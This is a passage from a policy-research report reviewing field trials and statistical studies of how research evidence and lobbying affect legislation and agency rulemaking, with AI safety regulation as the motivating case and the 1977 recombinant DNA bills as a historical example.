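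Zelizer repeated the trial in 2016 and also looked at legislators who shared an office suite with someone he had briefed. Pooling both years, he estimated that the effect on these officemates was about 60 percent as large as the effect of a briefing. A finding may therefore reach legislators who were not briefed. Trials that ignore this spread will tend to underestimate the effect of a briefing, because some of the control group hears the information second-hand.

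More cosponsors did not necessarily mean more laws. Zelizer told Grossmann about a bill to stop military-training courses from using up students' scholarship entitlement. It failed because it cost money, though its aim sounds like one few politicians would oppose. Only six of the 16 bills in the 2015 trial reached the House floor, and only one of those six drew any votes against it, so a little more support could hardly have changed the results of those votes.

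The 2016 repeat also compared the staffer with an outside advocate. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports it together with three later trials in a northern state. In the south, the advocate was a disabled veteran who knew many of the legislators and met them in their offices. In the north, professional lobbyists for colleges sent legislators short written material on education funding. Two of the northern trials concerned budget items, which legislators cannot cosponsor, so the researchers counted tweets of support in all three northern trials.

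| Trial | Who gave the information | Measure of support | Control | Lobbyist | Staffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, 2016 | Citizen advocate or caucus staffer, in person | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 13.5% | 26.7% |
| North, 2016 | College's in-house lobbyist, by email | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% | – |
| North, 2017 | The same lobbyist, by email and post | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% | – |
| North, 2018 | President of a trade association, by email | Tweet | 0% | 0% | – |

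Lobbyists had no detectable effect in any of the four trials. The southern trial is the most informative. After adjustment, the advocate's estimated effect was −1.2 percentage points with a standard error of 2.1, which makes a true increase of more than about 3 points unlikely. The northern trials are less informative because so few legislators tweeted. In 2018 no legislator in either group did, and counting tweets would have missed anyone a lobbyist persuaded in private.

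The staffer's adjusted effect on support is only 4.0 percentage points. The raw gap in the table is larger, at 26.7 percent against 16.3 percent, because two bills that were popular anyway came up unusually often, by chance, in the staffer's briefings.

An invented example shows how this inflates the raw figure. Suppose legislators cosponsor bill A half the time and bill B a tenth of the time, and briefings have no effect. If the control group contains equal numbers of both bills, its average support is 30 percent. If three-quarters of the briefings are about bill A, the briefed group's average is 40 percent. The ten-point gap comes entirely from the mix of bills. Camp and colleagues removed this distortion by comparing the briefed group's support for each bill with the control group's support for the same bill.

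The adjusted estimate has a standard error of 3.1 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a small negative effect to a gain of about 10 points. The 2016 trial alone does not establish that the staffer had any effect. The stronger evidence for an effect is that the estimate is close to the 5 points Zelizer found in 2015, when he had more than twice as many legislators to brief.

Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are wary of information from lobbyists and trust nonpartisan staff more. This is plausible, and the Bayesian account of source credibility would predict it. But the adjusted gap between the staffer and the advocate is only about 5 points, which could be chance, and the comparison involved just two people. Camp and colleagues say the staffer was the one from the 2015 trial, and Zelizer says he was that staffer. If the gap is real, it may be because legislators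 trusted the caucus or because he was better at explaining bills.

Camp and colleagues summarise two other trials, which also gave mixed results. Yan (2020) found that a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. Grose and colleagues (2022) had lobbyists approach legislators' staff about an education budget item. The legislators' public support rose by 12 percentage points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer out to dinner instead of talking in the capitol building, so the setting apparently mattered more than the information.

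The lobbyists in the Camp trials made their case when the bills' content was already largely final. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists' expertise might count for more earlier, when people are still drafting a bill or amending it in committee. The trials are consistent with that idea but do not test it, because the researchers didn't try the same lobbyists at an earlier stage.

### Brazilian mayors and reminder letters

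The clearest case of research changing an actual policy comes from Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran an experiment at a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in late 2016. They randomly invited 881 mayors to a 45-minute session on studies of taxpayer reminder letters and left 937 others uninvited. In one of those studies, from Peru, a simple reminder had raised tax compliance by 10 percent. Fifteen to 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent such reminders.

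Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality used reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from about 32 percent in the control group. Only 37.9 percent of the invited mayors attended, so the effect of an invitation was about 4 points (10.3 × 0.379). The 10.3-point estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a plausible range from roughly zero to 21.

This was close to the easiest case a researcher could hope for. A Brazilian mayor can adopt reminder letters without winning a vote. The letters are cheap and offend almost nobody, several randomized studies had already shown that they work, and the mayors wanted more revenue. The session took place shortly before the mayors began new four-year terms, at a convention run by an organisation they trusted. A rule that makes AI companies test their models differs in nearly all these respects. It costs companies money,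 experts disagree about how well the tests work, and many people must agree on its wording.

The trial is still useful for the rough calculation in the previous section. For a mayor who attended, three of the calculation's four steps were close to certain. The remaining step was whether the evidence changed the choice, and it did for about 15 percent of the mayors who would not otherwise have used reminders (10.3 out of 68.3). The earlier table used a guess of 30 percent for this step at the committee stage. Using 15 percent instead halves the chance of influence there, from 4.5 percent to a little over 2 percent. Evidence could well change fewer decisions about a contested safety rule than about reminder letters.

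Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that something other than the evidence may have persuaded the mayors. Some may have only learned that such letters exist, and a plain recommendation from the same presenters might have worked as well. To separate the effect of evidence from that of advice, a trial would need a third group that heard the recommendation without the studies.

A companion experiment suggests that officials pay attention to the quality of research. The team asked 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, to predict the effect of an early-childhood programme and then showed many of them the result of a real study. On average, the officials moved their predictions towards the result, and they moved further when the study had a large sample. But they gave less extra weight to large samples than they should have under statistical theory, and about a quarter did not change their predictions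 at all. Waiting for a bigger study would therefore probably make a research team's finding more persuasive, but by less than a statistician might expect.

### What the trials can show about stage

These trials don't establish that research works during drafting and fails later, because they differ in more than stage. The drafting trial in Congress offered offices repeated help from researchers on subjects the offices had chosen, and the outcome measured was wording. In the northern state, lobbyists sent brief material on subjects they had chosen themselves, and the outcome measured was a tweet. Any of these differences could explain the results even if stage had no effect. Zelizer's 2015 briefings, like the lobbyists' material, came after drafting, yet they won support.

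None of the trials randomly varied when evidence arrived during the life of one bill. The nearest thing comes from the two northern trials of 2016 and 2017, in which the same lobbyist promoted the same two budget items to mostly the same legislators. Camp and colleagues could therefore compare legislators according to the session in which they had received the research. By the end of the 2017 session, support was:

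- 2.4 percent where the legislator had received it in neither session;
- 3.2 percent where the legislator had received it only in the previous session;
- 3.2 percent where the legislator had received it only in the current session;
- 1.2 percent where the legislator had received it in both.

These percentages come from nine endorsements in 360 pairs of a legislator and a budget item. They provide no evidence that early or repeated contact helps, but the trials could easily have missed a sizeable effect with so few endorsements. The trials also compared one year's budget with the next, rather than drafting with committee or committee with the final vote.

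A proper test of whether the stage at which evidence arrives matters would have to randomize bills rather than legislators, because everyone in a chamber votes on the same text. Suppose that 5 percent of bills would gain a certain kind of safety clause without new evidence, and that evidence delivered at the right stage doubles this to 10 percent. A trial would need about 430 bills in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Testing early drafting, committee and final vote against a group that received no evidence would require four groups, or over 1,700 bills. Crowley and colleagues collected fewer than a quarter as many child and family bills from 96 congressional offices in six months.

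## Statistical studies of lobbying at each stage of a bill

Nobody has run the 1,700-bill trial that would show when evidence works best, but political scientists can compare existing bills that interest groups lobbied on with bills they left alone and see which advanced. The trials with legislators did not measure that outcome. There are many bills to compare, since American state legislators introduce more than 100,000 a year, according to Kroeger's *Ghostwriting Legislation* (2026). However, groups choose where to lobby, so a difference between the two sets of bills may have little to do with the lobbying.

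### Opposition to bills in three states

Few legislatures make groups disclose which side of a bill they are on, so scholars usually collect positions for only some bills. Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin do require disclosure. In *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, Butler and Miller (2022) used those records to study bills in all three states. They found that lobbying predicted a bill's outcome, most strongly when groups lobbied against it.

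Butler and Miller then tested whether groups might win over individual legislators, which they call vote buying, or affect which bills move forward at all, which they call agenda control. For example, if five members of a nine-member committee favour a bill on testing AI models, opponents can defeat it 5 to 4 by changing one supporter's mind. If they instead persuade the chair not to schedule the bill, it dies without a vote, with five members still in favour.

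Butler and Miller found that lobbying did not win votes on the committees responsible for the bills, but it strongly predicted which existing bills the legislature put on its agenda. This stage comes later than the agenda-setting that precedes a bill. Their findings are consistent with the field trials in which lobbyists failed to win individual legislators' public support. They also suggest that someone with evidence against a bill should take it to whoever schedules bills rather than brief every committee member. But recorded votes may understate persuasion, because where a chair can shelve a bill, the most successful lobbying may kill it before anyone votes.

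### California bills with outside sponsors

California's sponsors get involved earlier, since they often write the bill before a legislator introduces it. Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, used the legislature's staff analyses to identify the sponsors of bills from 1993 to 2014. Outside sponsors backed 40 percent of the bills introduced and over 60 percent of those that became law.

Those shares imply that a sponsored bill was at least 2.25 times as likely to become law as an unsponsored one. Sponsored bills made up 40 percent of bills introduced and at least 60 percent of laws, while unsponsored bills made up 60 percent of bills introduced and at most 40 percent of laws, so the ratio is at least (60/40) ÷ (40/60), or 2.25. The pattern was similar in the 2013–2014 session, when the legislature defeated 28 percent of sponsored bills and 50 percent of all bills, according to KQED's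 *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law*.

Kroeger also found that legislators use fewer group bills as they gain experience. This fits Hall and Deardorff's idea that lobbying is a form of help, because newcomers presumably have the most trouble writing a bill alone. A research group with a workable rule might find a first-term member more receptive than a veteran.

These figures show whether a bill passed, but not how much of the sponsor's wording remained. Bills with outside sponsors can also fail to become law. California's governor vetoed one, the AI safety bill SB 1047, in 2024.

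### Most proposals in Washington go nowhere

Counting bills leaves out ideas that never became bills. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) set out to sample everything that lobbyists in Washington were working on, including issues nobody else would notice. They drew organisations from federal lobbying reports, favouring the most active, and asked a staff lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had worked on. The 98 issues ranged from trade relations with China to what Medicaid pays social workers in nursing facilities. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

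Little happened on most of the issues. Whether a group was defending existing policy was one of the best single predictors of its success, and a better one than how much money it had. Defenders win whenever Congress runs out of time or can't agree. A researcher therefore starts at a disadvantage when asking for a new duty to test AI models, but has the advantage when opposing the repeal of an existing duty.

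The sample also shows why success rates measured only at the late stages can mislead. If Congress ignores 80 of 100 proposals, votes on the other 20 and passes 12, the success rate in a study of votes will be 60 percent, although only 12 percent of all the proposals succeeded.

Government officials made up about 40 percent of the 2,221 advocates whom Baumgartner and colleagues identified. Neutral decision-makers were rare, and most were agency officials or technical staff at offices like the Congressional Budget Office, whose estimates of a bill's cost can have a large effect on a debate. Technical staff may therefore be a better audience for a safety finding than their low profile suggests, though Baumgartner and colleagues did not test this.

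### Support and expertise at the European Commission

In Brussels, an idea that the Commission turns down may leave no public document for scholars to count. For *Information, politicization, and reputation*, Stevens and Willems (2024) interviewed officials in 2022 from 37 Commission units working on the European Green Deal, the EU's climate and environment programme. They asked each official to name one issue that had reached the Commission's agenda and one that had not. The interviews yielded 65 issues, 33 of which had reached the agenda, and 158 interest groups.

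The officials said what each group had mainly offered them. Some groups relied on expert information about the technical, legal or economic side of an issue. Others emphasised how much support they had from the public or their own members. Stevens and Willems measured success in two ways: whether the issue's fate matched the group's wishes, and whether the official named the group as influential. Their statistical model gives these chances of success:

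| Type of issue | Got its way: support | Got its way: expertise | Named influential: support | Named influential: expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little media coverage (1 article per outlet) | 60% | 40% | 56% | 31% |
| Heavy media coverage (15 articles per outlet) | 75% | 44% | 70% | 20% |
| 3 groups active | 51% | 44% | 49% | 28% |
| 10 groups active | 70% | 41% | 62% | 25% |

Groups that emphasised support did better overall than those that relied on expertise. Stevens and Willems conclude that the two approaches did not differ systematically on quiet issues. This is plausible where only three groups were active, since the gap in success was only 7 points. It is less convincing for issues with little coverage, where the gap was 20 points and each estimate had a standard error of only about 6. Expertise was not much more effective on quiet issues. Groups that relied on it got their way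 40 to 44 percent of the time in every row, so the gap changed mainly because the effectiveness of showing support changed.

The same officials reported both what a group had offered and whether it was influential, so part of this pattern could come from officials wanting the Commission to look responsive. The researchers also warn that support was especially likely to matter for the Green Deal, a flagship programme that needed public backing. "Expert information" included legal and cost arguments, so the results don't isolate the effect of scientific findings.

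Stevens (2023), in *Lobbying across policy stages*, argues that expertise becomes more useful once the European Commission starts drafting. The Commission wants to look responsive when it chooses priorities, so it needs to know who supports an idea, but when it writes a proposal it wants to look competent and needs technical, legal and economic knowledge. The paper is theoretical and illustrates the argument with one case, the EU's law on products linked to deforestation, which Stevens says is not a test of the argument.

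Environmental groups campaigned for the law from early 2019, relying on a poll in which 87 percent of respondents wanted legislation to protect forests. The Commission put the issue on its work programme in October 2020. Industry groups then focused on narrowing the proposal, citing overlapping laws, trade barriers and administrative costs. The November 2021 proposal covered only forests and six commodities, leaving out savannahs, wetlands, maize and rubber.

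All five environmental groups in the case relied mainly on public pressure and all five industry groups on expertise, so we can't tell whether industry won the narrower scope because of its method or would have won it anyway. The environmental groups had also submitted scientific data on the destruction of other ecosystems, but the Commission called a broader law "premature", citing a lack of practical experience. The expertise that seems to have mattered was about whether officials could enforce the rule. A laboratory that has measured a danger may similarly need a partner who can show how a safety rule would work in practice.

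In later research, Stevens found that citizen groups have more influence than business over what reaches the EU's agenda, especially when they attract media attention. But he warns in *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting* that the EU's current drive for deregulation may give business the advantage again.

### Whether the Commission's wording survives

Parliament or the Council can still remove a finding that gets into the Commission's proposal. *Consultations with interest groups and the empowerment of executives* (Bunea and Thomson, 2014) studied 151 disputed issues in 54 proposals. Officials and other informants placed each institution's position on a scale from 0 to 100. In a law on carbon emissions from cars, for example, 0 meant basing the rules on a car's weight and 100 meant basing them on its footprint, which favoured makers of lighter cars. The Commission wanted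 to use weight, held an open consultation with 45 groups, and got its way in the Council.

Across the sample, the final law matched the Commission's position on 27 percent of issues when the Commission had held an open consultation and on 14 percent when it had not. Large consultations had the strongest association with success. After adjusting for the Commission's support among legislators and how technical the proposal was, Bunea and Thomson estimated a 44 percent chance of success when more than 150 groups took part, compared with 11 percent when there was no open consultation. Closed consultations with selected groups made no detectable difference.

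Legislators' support for the Commission's positions was almost the same with and without consultation, at 37 to 38 percent on an index weighted by voting power and interest in the issue. This suggests that consulting does not help the Commission by leading it to write proposals that legislators already like. Bunea and Thomson infer that consultation strengthens the Commission in informal bargaining, because it can claim to know the subject and to have listened.

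This is possible, but the Commission decides when to consult, and it may consult most widely on the proposals it has prepared best. The estimate for large consultations comes from eight proposals, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 27 to 61 percent. The study also measures the Commission's success rather than the groups', so it does not show that anything they submitted changed the text.

The rough calculation for each stage gave a change made in early drafting a 40 percent chance of surviving into law. The study suggests that 14 to 27 percent is more realistic for a disputed clause, which would lower the chance of influence through early drafting from 2.9 percent to between 1 and 2 percent. Undisputed clauses were not in the sample and presumably survive much more often. The measure is also strict, because it counts a compromise as a failure.

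### Three obstacles to causal claims

Groups often lobby on bills whose prospects are already good or bad. In an invented set of 1,000 bills, 200 are popular and pass 60 percent of the time, while 800 are unpopular and pass 10 percent of the time. Groups sponsor half of the popular bills and a tenth of the unpopular ones, and their sponsorship has no effect. The sponsored bills still pass 38 percent of the time and the rest 16 percent, a ratio of about 2.3, which is roughly what the Californian figures imply.

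Kroeger partly addressed this problem by comparing sponsored bills with unsponsored ones that had similar recorded characteristics, and sponsorship still predicted passage. But a sponsor may have gauged legislators' support before committing to a bill, and no database contains what it learned.

Estimates of the effect of opposition may be biased the other way. Groups have little reason to fight a bill that is going to die, so the bills they oppose may have better prospects than average. If so, Butler and Miller would be understating the effect of opposition. But many groups may oppose a bill because it is badly designed, and it might have failed without them.

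Private contacts are another obstacle, because they usually leave no record. Even California's sponsor records are incomplete. Lake Tahoe News' *Interest groups often write legislation* reports an analysis that found a listed sponsor for 27 percent of the roughly 4,800 bills introduced in 2011–2012. It says lobbyists were behind more bills, because staff sometimes failed to flag a sponsor and legislators completely rewrote some bills in the last days of the session. Sponsorship also has no agreed definition, and legislative staff gave KQED a range of answers when asked what it means. A scientist who answers an aide's questions by phone probably doesn't appear in any of these records.

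It is also easier to detect that a group blocked a bill than that it improved one, because finding an improved clause requires comparing drafts and knowing what each group wanted. In the deforestation case, a scholar who counted only whether the proposal advanced would record a defeat for industry, even though industry groups got the narrower scope they had asked for. Opposition may therefore appear stronger in the state data than it is.

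Better disclosure would help scholars study how lobbying changes bills. Colorado lets groups report that they want to amend a bill, and Montana has a similar category, according to Reinvent Albany's *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026). Scholars could use those entries to find the bills that groups wanted to change, then compare the drafts. A New York bill would require groups to disclose their positions in that state too.

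### How far the results apply to researchers

None of these estimates is specific to universities or laboratories, which usually lack the money, members and votes that interest groups can offer. Of the three, lack of money may matter least. Baumgartner and colleagues found that money predicted success less well than defending existing policy did, and Stevens and Willems found that groups with more staff in Brussels were no more influential. However, Stevens and Willems studied only groups that already had access to the Commission, so their result may not apply to a team without contacts there.

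Lack of members is probably a bigger handicap for a laboratory when officials are choosing which problems to take up, because it can show that a danger is real but not that a million people want action. It could take its finding to a consumer group or trade union with many members, but if the Commission then acted, it would be hard to tell whether the evidence or the membership had persuaded it.

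Researchers also can't assume they would have the same control as lobbying groups over which bills advance. A committee chair may shelve a bill to avoid a fight with powerful groups that oppose it, and a critical research paper doesn't create that risk. The paper might still give those groups a better argument, or persuade a chair who already had doubts.

The Californian figures are useful to researchers even if sponsorship has no effect on passage, because a reliable correlation is enough to predict which bills are likely to become law. Other things being equal, a team with time to help on only one bill should choose one with an outside sponsor and little organised opposition, and offer to help the sponsor with the technical definitions before a legislator introduces the bill.

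## Studies of research submitted to government agencies

Legislatures leave much of the detail of a law to agencies, so researchers who missed the chance to influence a bill can still try to influence the rules that follow it. Most US federal agencies also post the comments they receive online, leaving a public record of how findings reached the drafters. This makes evidence easier for scholars to trace in agencies than in legislatures.

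An agency that wants to make a binding rule normally publishes a draft, invites anyone to submit written comments, and then issues a final version. This procedure, called notice-and-comment rulemaking, comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency must consider significant comments and respond to them. Levin (2025) explains that courts long treated this duty as part of the test for whether a rule was arbitrary, until the Supreme Court described it as a procedural requirement about a decade ago. People who object to a final rule can sue, and judges review the record of what the agency received and how it responded. Federal agencies publish over 2,000 final rules a year on average, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress.

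### Citations in comments on AI

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counted the sources that commenters cited in 40 federal dockets on AI. A docket is the public file on a proposed rule or a request for information. The researchers chose only dockets that had led to some government response, such as a guidance document or a white paper. Ten agencies had received 13,698 comments in these dockets. The researchers analyzed the 2,664 that remained after they removed comments shorter than two pages, copies of campaign letters and files with no readable text.

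A language model then extracted the citations. In a test sample, it found 81 to 90 percent of the citations that human readers had marked, depending on the citation style. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and used a statistical model to compare commenters whose comments were equally long. The table gives each group's citations as a multiple of the number for businesses.

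| Commenter | All citations | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| University | 2.4 | about 8 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A business comment of typical length had about four citations, while a university comment of the same length had between nine and ten. Some scholars worry about "information capture", in which companies gain control of a regulator by overwhelming it with technical material. Tran and colleagues found little sign that companies do this through public comments alone.

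Counting citations can miss a lot of evidence. If a developer describes its own unpublished test results in a comment, the count doesn't include them, and the team also left out any reports that commenters attached. Both choices probably make companies look less informative than they were, since developers know the most about their own models. Companies also have lobbyists and are invited to testify, so the agency may still receive information that they leave out of their comments.

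Preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review, made up 41.9 percent of the 4,451 citations to research articles. The share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Journals or conferences had later published 43.5 percent of the 921 different preprints, and some of the rest were probably too recent to have been published. Agencies evidently receive a lot of unreviewed work on AI, but nobody has measured whether officials give it less weight.

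Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 56 percent also cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of them produced more than half of all self-citations. These 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as companies and trade associations. Ten citations in such a comment may give an official far fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence.

Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", the political scientist Roger Pielke's term for experts who widen the range of options instead of promoting one. The data are not enough to support this description, because the researchers did not record which policies the comments favoured, and a group can cite forty varied sources in support of a single demand.

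Most importantly, the study measures the evidence submitted to agencies, not its influence on regulation. Many of the 40 dockets have not led to any regulation, so there was no final text to compare with the comments. Officials may have rewritten a rule because of a university's ten citations, or they may never have read the university's comment.

### Whether comments change the text

Love (2026), in *Hearing, not heeding*, examined the final texts of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. He used software that compares the meaning of passages to track changes in the binding provisions, which he separated from the preamble, where the agency explains itself and answers comments. For about two-thirds of their citations to comments, agencies made no responsive change to the binding text. They regularly cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues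 that agencies do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

Former regulators give a more encouraging account. Tran and colleagues cite a survey by Topazian, McGinty and Hearne in which 115 people who had worked on rules at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations.

Both findings can be true, as an invented example shows. Suppose agencies cite 100 comments, 20 of which contain useful data. If 12 of those 20 lead to a change, and 21 of the other 80 do, then 67 citations come with no change, as in Love's results. Yet the cited comments with data would lead to a change 60 percent of the time, against 26 percent for the others. Neither study tested whether data makes a comment more likely to change the text, but a low average is compatible with such an effect.

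Regulators can also value data that doesn't lead them to change a proposal. A laboratory might send measurements confirming that a proposed testing threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones. The agency would welcome them and would cite them in its defence if a company sued, but it would leave the threshold where it was. Love would count this as another citation without a change. The measurements could still have influence in the sense used in this report, if the agency would otherwise have dropped the threshold.

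Each source also has limits. Officials may remember their work as more open to evidence than it was. When a text changes after an agency cites a comment, the comment may not be the reason, since other commenters may have asked for the same thing or the agency may have already wanted the change.

Agencies seem more willing to clarify a rule's wording than to change its policy. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* reports that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to alter the policy succeeded significantly less often. Agencies wrote their most detailed replies to objections about a rule's legal basis but rarely changed the policy in response, which fits Love's argument about defensible records. At this stage, a researcher who points out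 an ambiguous definition of "model" probably has a better chance of getting a change than one who wants the rule to cover twice as many companies.

Evidence can also change an agency's reasoning without changing the rule. In *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking*, Costa, Desmarais and Hird (2019) studied the comments on one major EPA proposal. They tested whether the research cited in the agency's impact analysis, its official assessment of what the rule would do, shifted towards the research mentioned in the comments. Comments from members of Congress and industry groups had the strongest effect. The study covers only one rule, but it suggests that the agency's choice of research depended partly on who had cited it.

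Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, found a more encouraging pattern at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. From 2010 to 2022, the commission responded more to high-quality comments from members of Congress than to comments from powerful members such as committee chairs. However, he measured responsiveness by whether the final rule cited the comment, and according to Love's results, citation is a poor guide to whether the text changed.

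### Contact before a rule is proposed

An agency has often made its main choices by the time it publishes a draft. Courts are critical of final rules that go beyond the scope of the proposal, so officials have a legal reason to settle the structure early. Some comments may also be written for use in court. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe earlier research in which organised groups submitted massive comments that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits.

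*The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (Yackee, 2011) examined private lobbying before agencies publish a draft rule. It covered 19 rules from seven transport-related agencies. Each rule had begun with an advance notice, in which an agency asks for views before writing a proposal. Yackee's team interviewed 133 people who had commented on these notices and asked whether they had also talked privately with officials. Almost 40 percent of those who answered said they had. The researchers then compared each notice with the later proposal, or with the announcement that the agency was dropping the rule, to see whether the agency had moved towards more or less regulation.

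The estimated chance that a rule moved in the direction a participant wanted was 58 percent without private contact and 82 percent with it. Participants who made private contact were also more likely to have given officials data, scientific studies or suggested wording. Yackee found signs that private contact can also block a rule. Private contact raised the estimated chance of getting the desired outcome by about 41 percentage points among the seven rules that agencies withdrew, compared with 18 points among the rules that agencies completed. She treats this comparison as suggestive because the withdrawn rules supplied only 41 of the responses.

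Her measure of success is crude. If an agency weakened a rule, everyone who had wanted it weaker counted as successful, including people the officials ignored. People who can get an official on the phone may also be more persuasive for other reasons, such as a long working relationship. The results support the view that private contact can change a rule, but the 24-point gap is probably not a good estimate of the effect of a single call.

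Businesses made only 31 percent of the private contacts in Yackee's sample, and a mixed group that included academics, think tanks, public interest groups and unions made another 31 percent. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011), which covers 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, reports a much larger share for industry. The EPA recorded an average of 178 contacts with outside groups before proposing each rule. Industry accounted for about 170 of them, state regulators for nine and public interest groups for less than one (averages are rounded). About half of the industry contacts followed the EPA's own formal requests for information, so the agency needed and sought much of this material.

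Industry also sent 81 percent of the later public comments. Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made changes on 13 of them. Of the significant changes, 83 percent weakened the rule. Wagner and colleagues could not make the same comparison for the earlier stage because outside groups were often involved before the EPA had a first draft. Researchers cannot show from a rule's text alone that evidence changed the rule unless they have a draft that predates the evidence.

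Wagner and colleagues quote an interview by the political scientist Cary Coglianese that describes an example of such early help. A corporate official had spent about nine months turning the company's own design and operating standards into a 300-page draft regulation, with technical data, before the EPA had really begun work. The official thought it had "a tremendous impact", though that is the company's own judgement. The example fits Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as help, since the company supplied both the evidence and the draft.

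A safety laboratory could try something similar on a smaller scale, with test results and a page of proposed definitions. It would not always need private access, because agencies use requests for information, including some in the AI dockets, to collect views before they settle on a rule. A public comment at that stage may arrive while the text can still change.

### Research cited in Congress and in state reports

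Scholars have also studied the research that Congress cites and found little overlap between the parties. *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) examined congressional committee reports, hearings and think tank publications. Of the nearly 200,000 scientific papers these documents cited, only 6.7 percent appeared in both parties' documents, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in politics united in science*. An earlier study by Furnas, LaPira and Wang found a similar overlap of 5 to 6 percent, according to IFLScience's *Dramatic differences exist in how Republicans and Democrats use science when policymaking*.

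The overlap is low partly because a paper with only one citation cannot have been cited by both parties. The documents contained roughly 425,000 citations, or about two per paper. If 80 percent of the papers had only one, the overlap could not exceed 20 percent even if politicians paid no attention to party. The 6.7 percent overlap is low, but the proper comparison is with a figure well below 100 percent.

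The overlap varies a great deal by subject. Furnas and Wang found that shared citations were concentrated in monetary policy and healthcare and absent in climate, inequality, and race and gender. Furnas says in Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan cited science is rarely used by policymakers* that the cited research seems to divide more along party lines when its subject is more political. If AI safety follows the same pattern, researchers may find it easier to reach both parties before the subject becomes partisan. It could also be that subjects stay less partisan when both parties already accept the same research.

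Findings often reach government second-hand. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) analysed about 2 million policy documents from 1998 to 2021. When government bodies cited outside policy documents that drew on scientific papers, those documents most often came from think tanks. Congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control. Anyone tracing how a study influenced a bill may therefore have to look for a think tank report that cited it. A laboratory that works with only one think tank may also lose its audience when the majority changes.

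In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared official state reports on AI with research on human-computer interaction, which studies how people use computer systems and how those systems affect them. They found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of these had published reports. They checked the risks in the reports against the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks compiled from academic literature. The reports gave more weight to benefits than to risks, and their discussion of risks was often brief and vague. The reports also tended to treat each risk separately, whereas the academic work stresses how a system's effects depend on the people and institutions around it.

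The mismatch means that many of the reports gave legislators little technical detail to put into a bill. The committees may still have read the research and decided that other matters were more urgent for their state, and Migineishvili and colleagues say that neither side's view is ideal. Committees in another 13 states had not yet published anything, so researchers there could still offer their findings before the first reports came out.

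## Earlier technology laws: five cases of technical evidence

Averages over hundreds of bills can't explain why a particular clause changed. The records of five disputes over earlier technologies let us compare dated drafts with dated findings, although some records are much better than others. In the oldest dispute, over genetic engineering, the evidence worked against the law.

### Recombinant DNA, 1977 to 1978

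Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In July 1974 a group of biologists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to defer certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. They feared that bacteria might spread new combinations of genes, though they had no evidence of harm. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published safety guidelines in July 1976. Some critics objected that privately funded research would not have to follow them, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

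In 1977 Congress considered bills to regulate the research, chiefly Senator Edward Kennedy's S. 1217 and H.R. 7897 in the House. Legal commentators that year thought there was nearly a consensus for some kind of federal law.

While the bills were pending, new findings arrived, mostly about K12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* used in many of the experiments. On 14 July 1977 Sherwood Gorbach of Tufts University reported to the NIH director on a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts. The roughly 50 participants had agreed unanimously that inserting DNA could not turn K12 into an epidemic pathogen, as Sullivan recounts in *Legislative the Laboratories*. Researchers at the workshop had also described tests on human volunteers.

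Scientists had started to oppose the legislation before the workshop reported. In April, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss sent the NIH director a letter with evidence for relaxing the guidelines, and circulated many copies. In June, 137 scientists at a research conference signed a letter to Congress against Kennedy's bill. Both letters appear in Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a 1977 article hostile to regulation.

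Support for the bills then declined. The 1978 version was only an interim measure. Its drafters had simplified the opening findings and stressed that the risk was uncertain. Congress enacted neither version, and the NIH guidelines remained the main federal control.

The case passes the test of timing because the 1978 text came after both Curtiss's letter and the workshop. It also passes the test of a documented route, because scientists wrote to Congress directly and a House subcommittee held 12 days of hearings between 29 March and 8 September 1977, two of them after Gorbach's report (House Committee on Science and Technology, *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research*, 1977, title page).

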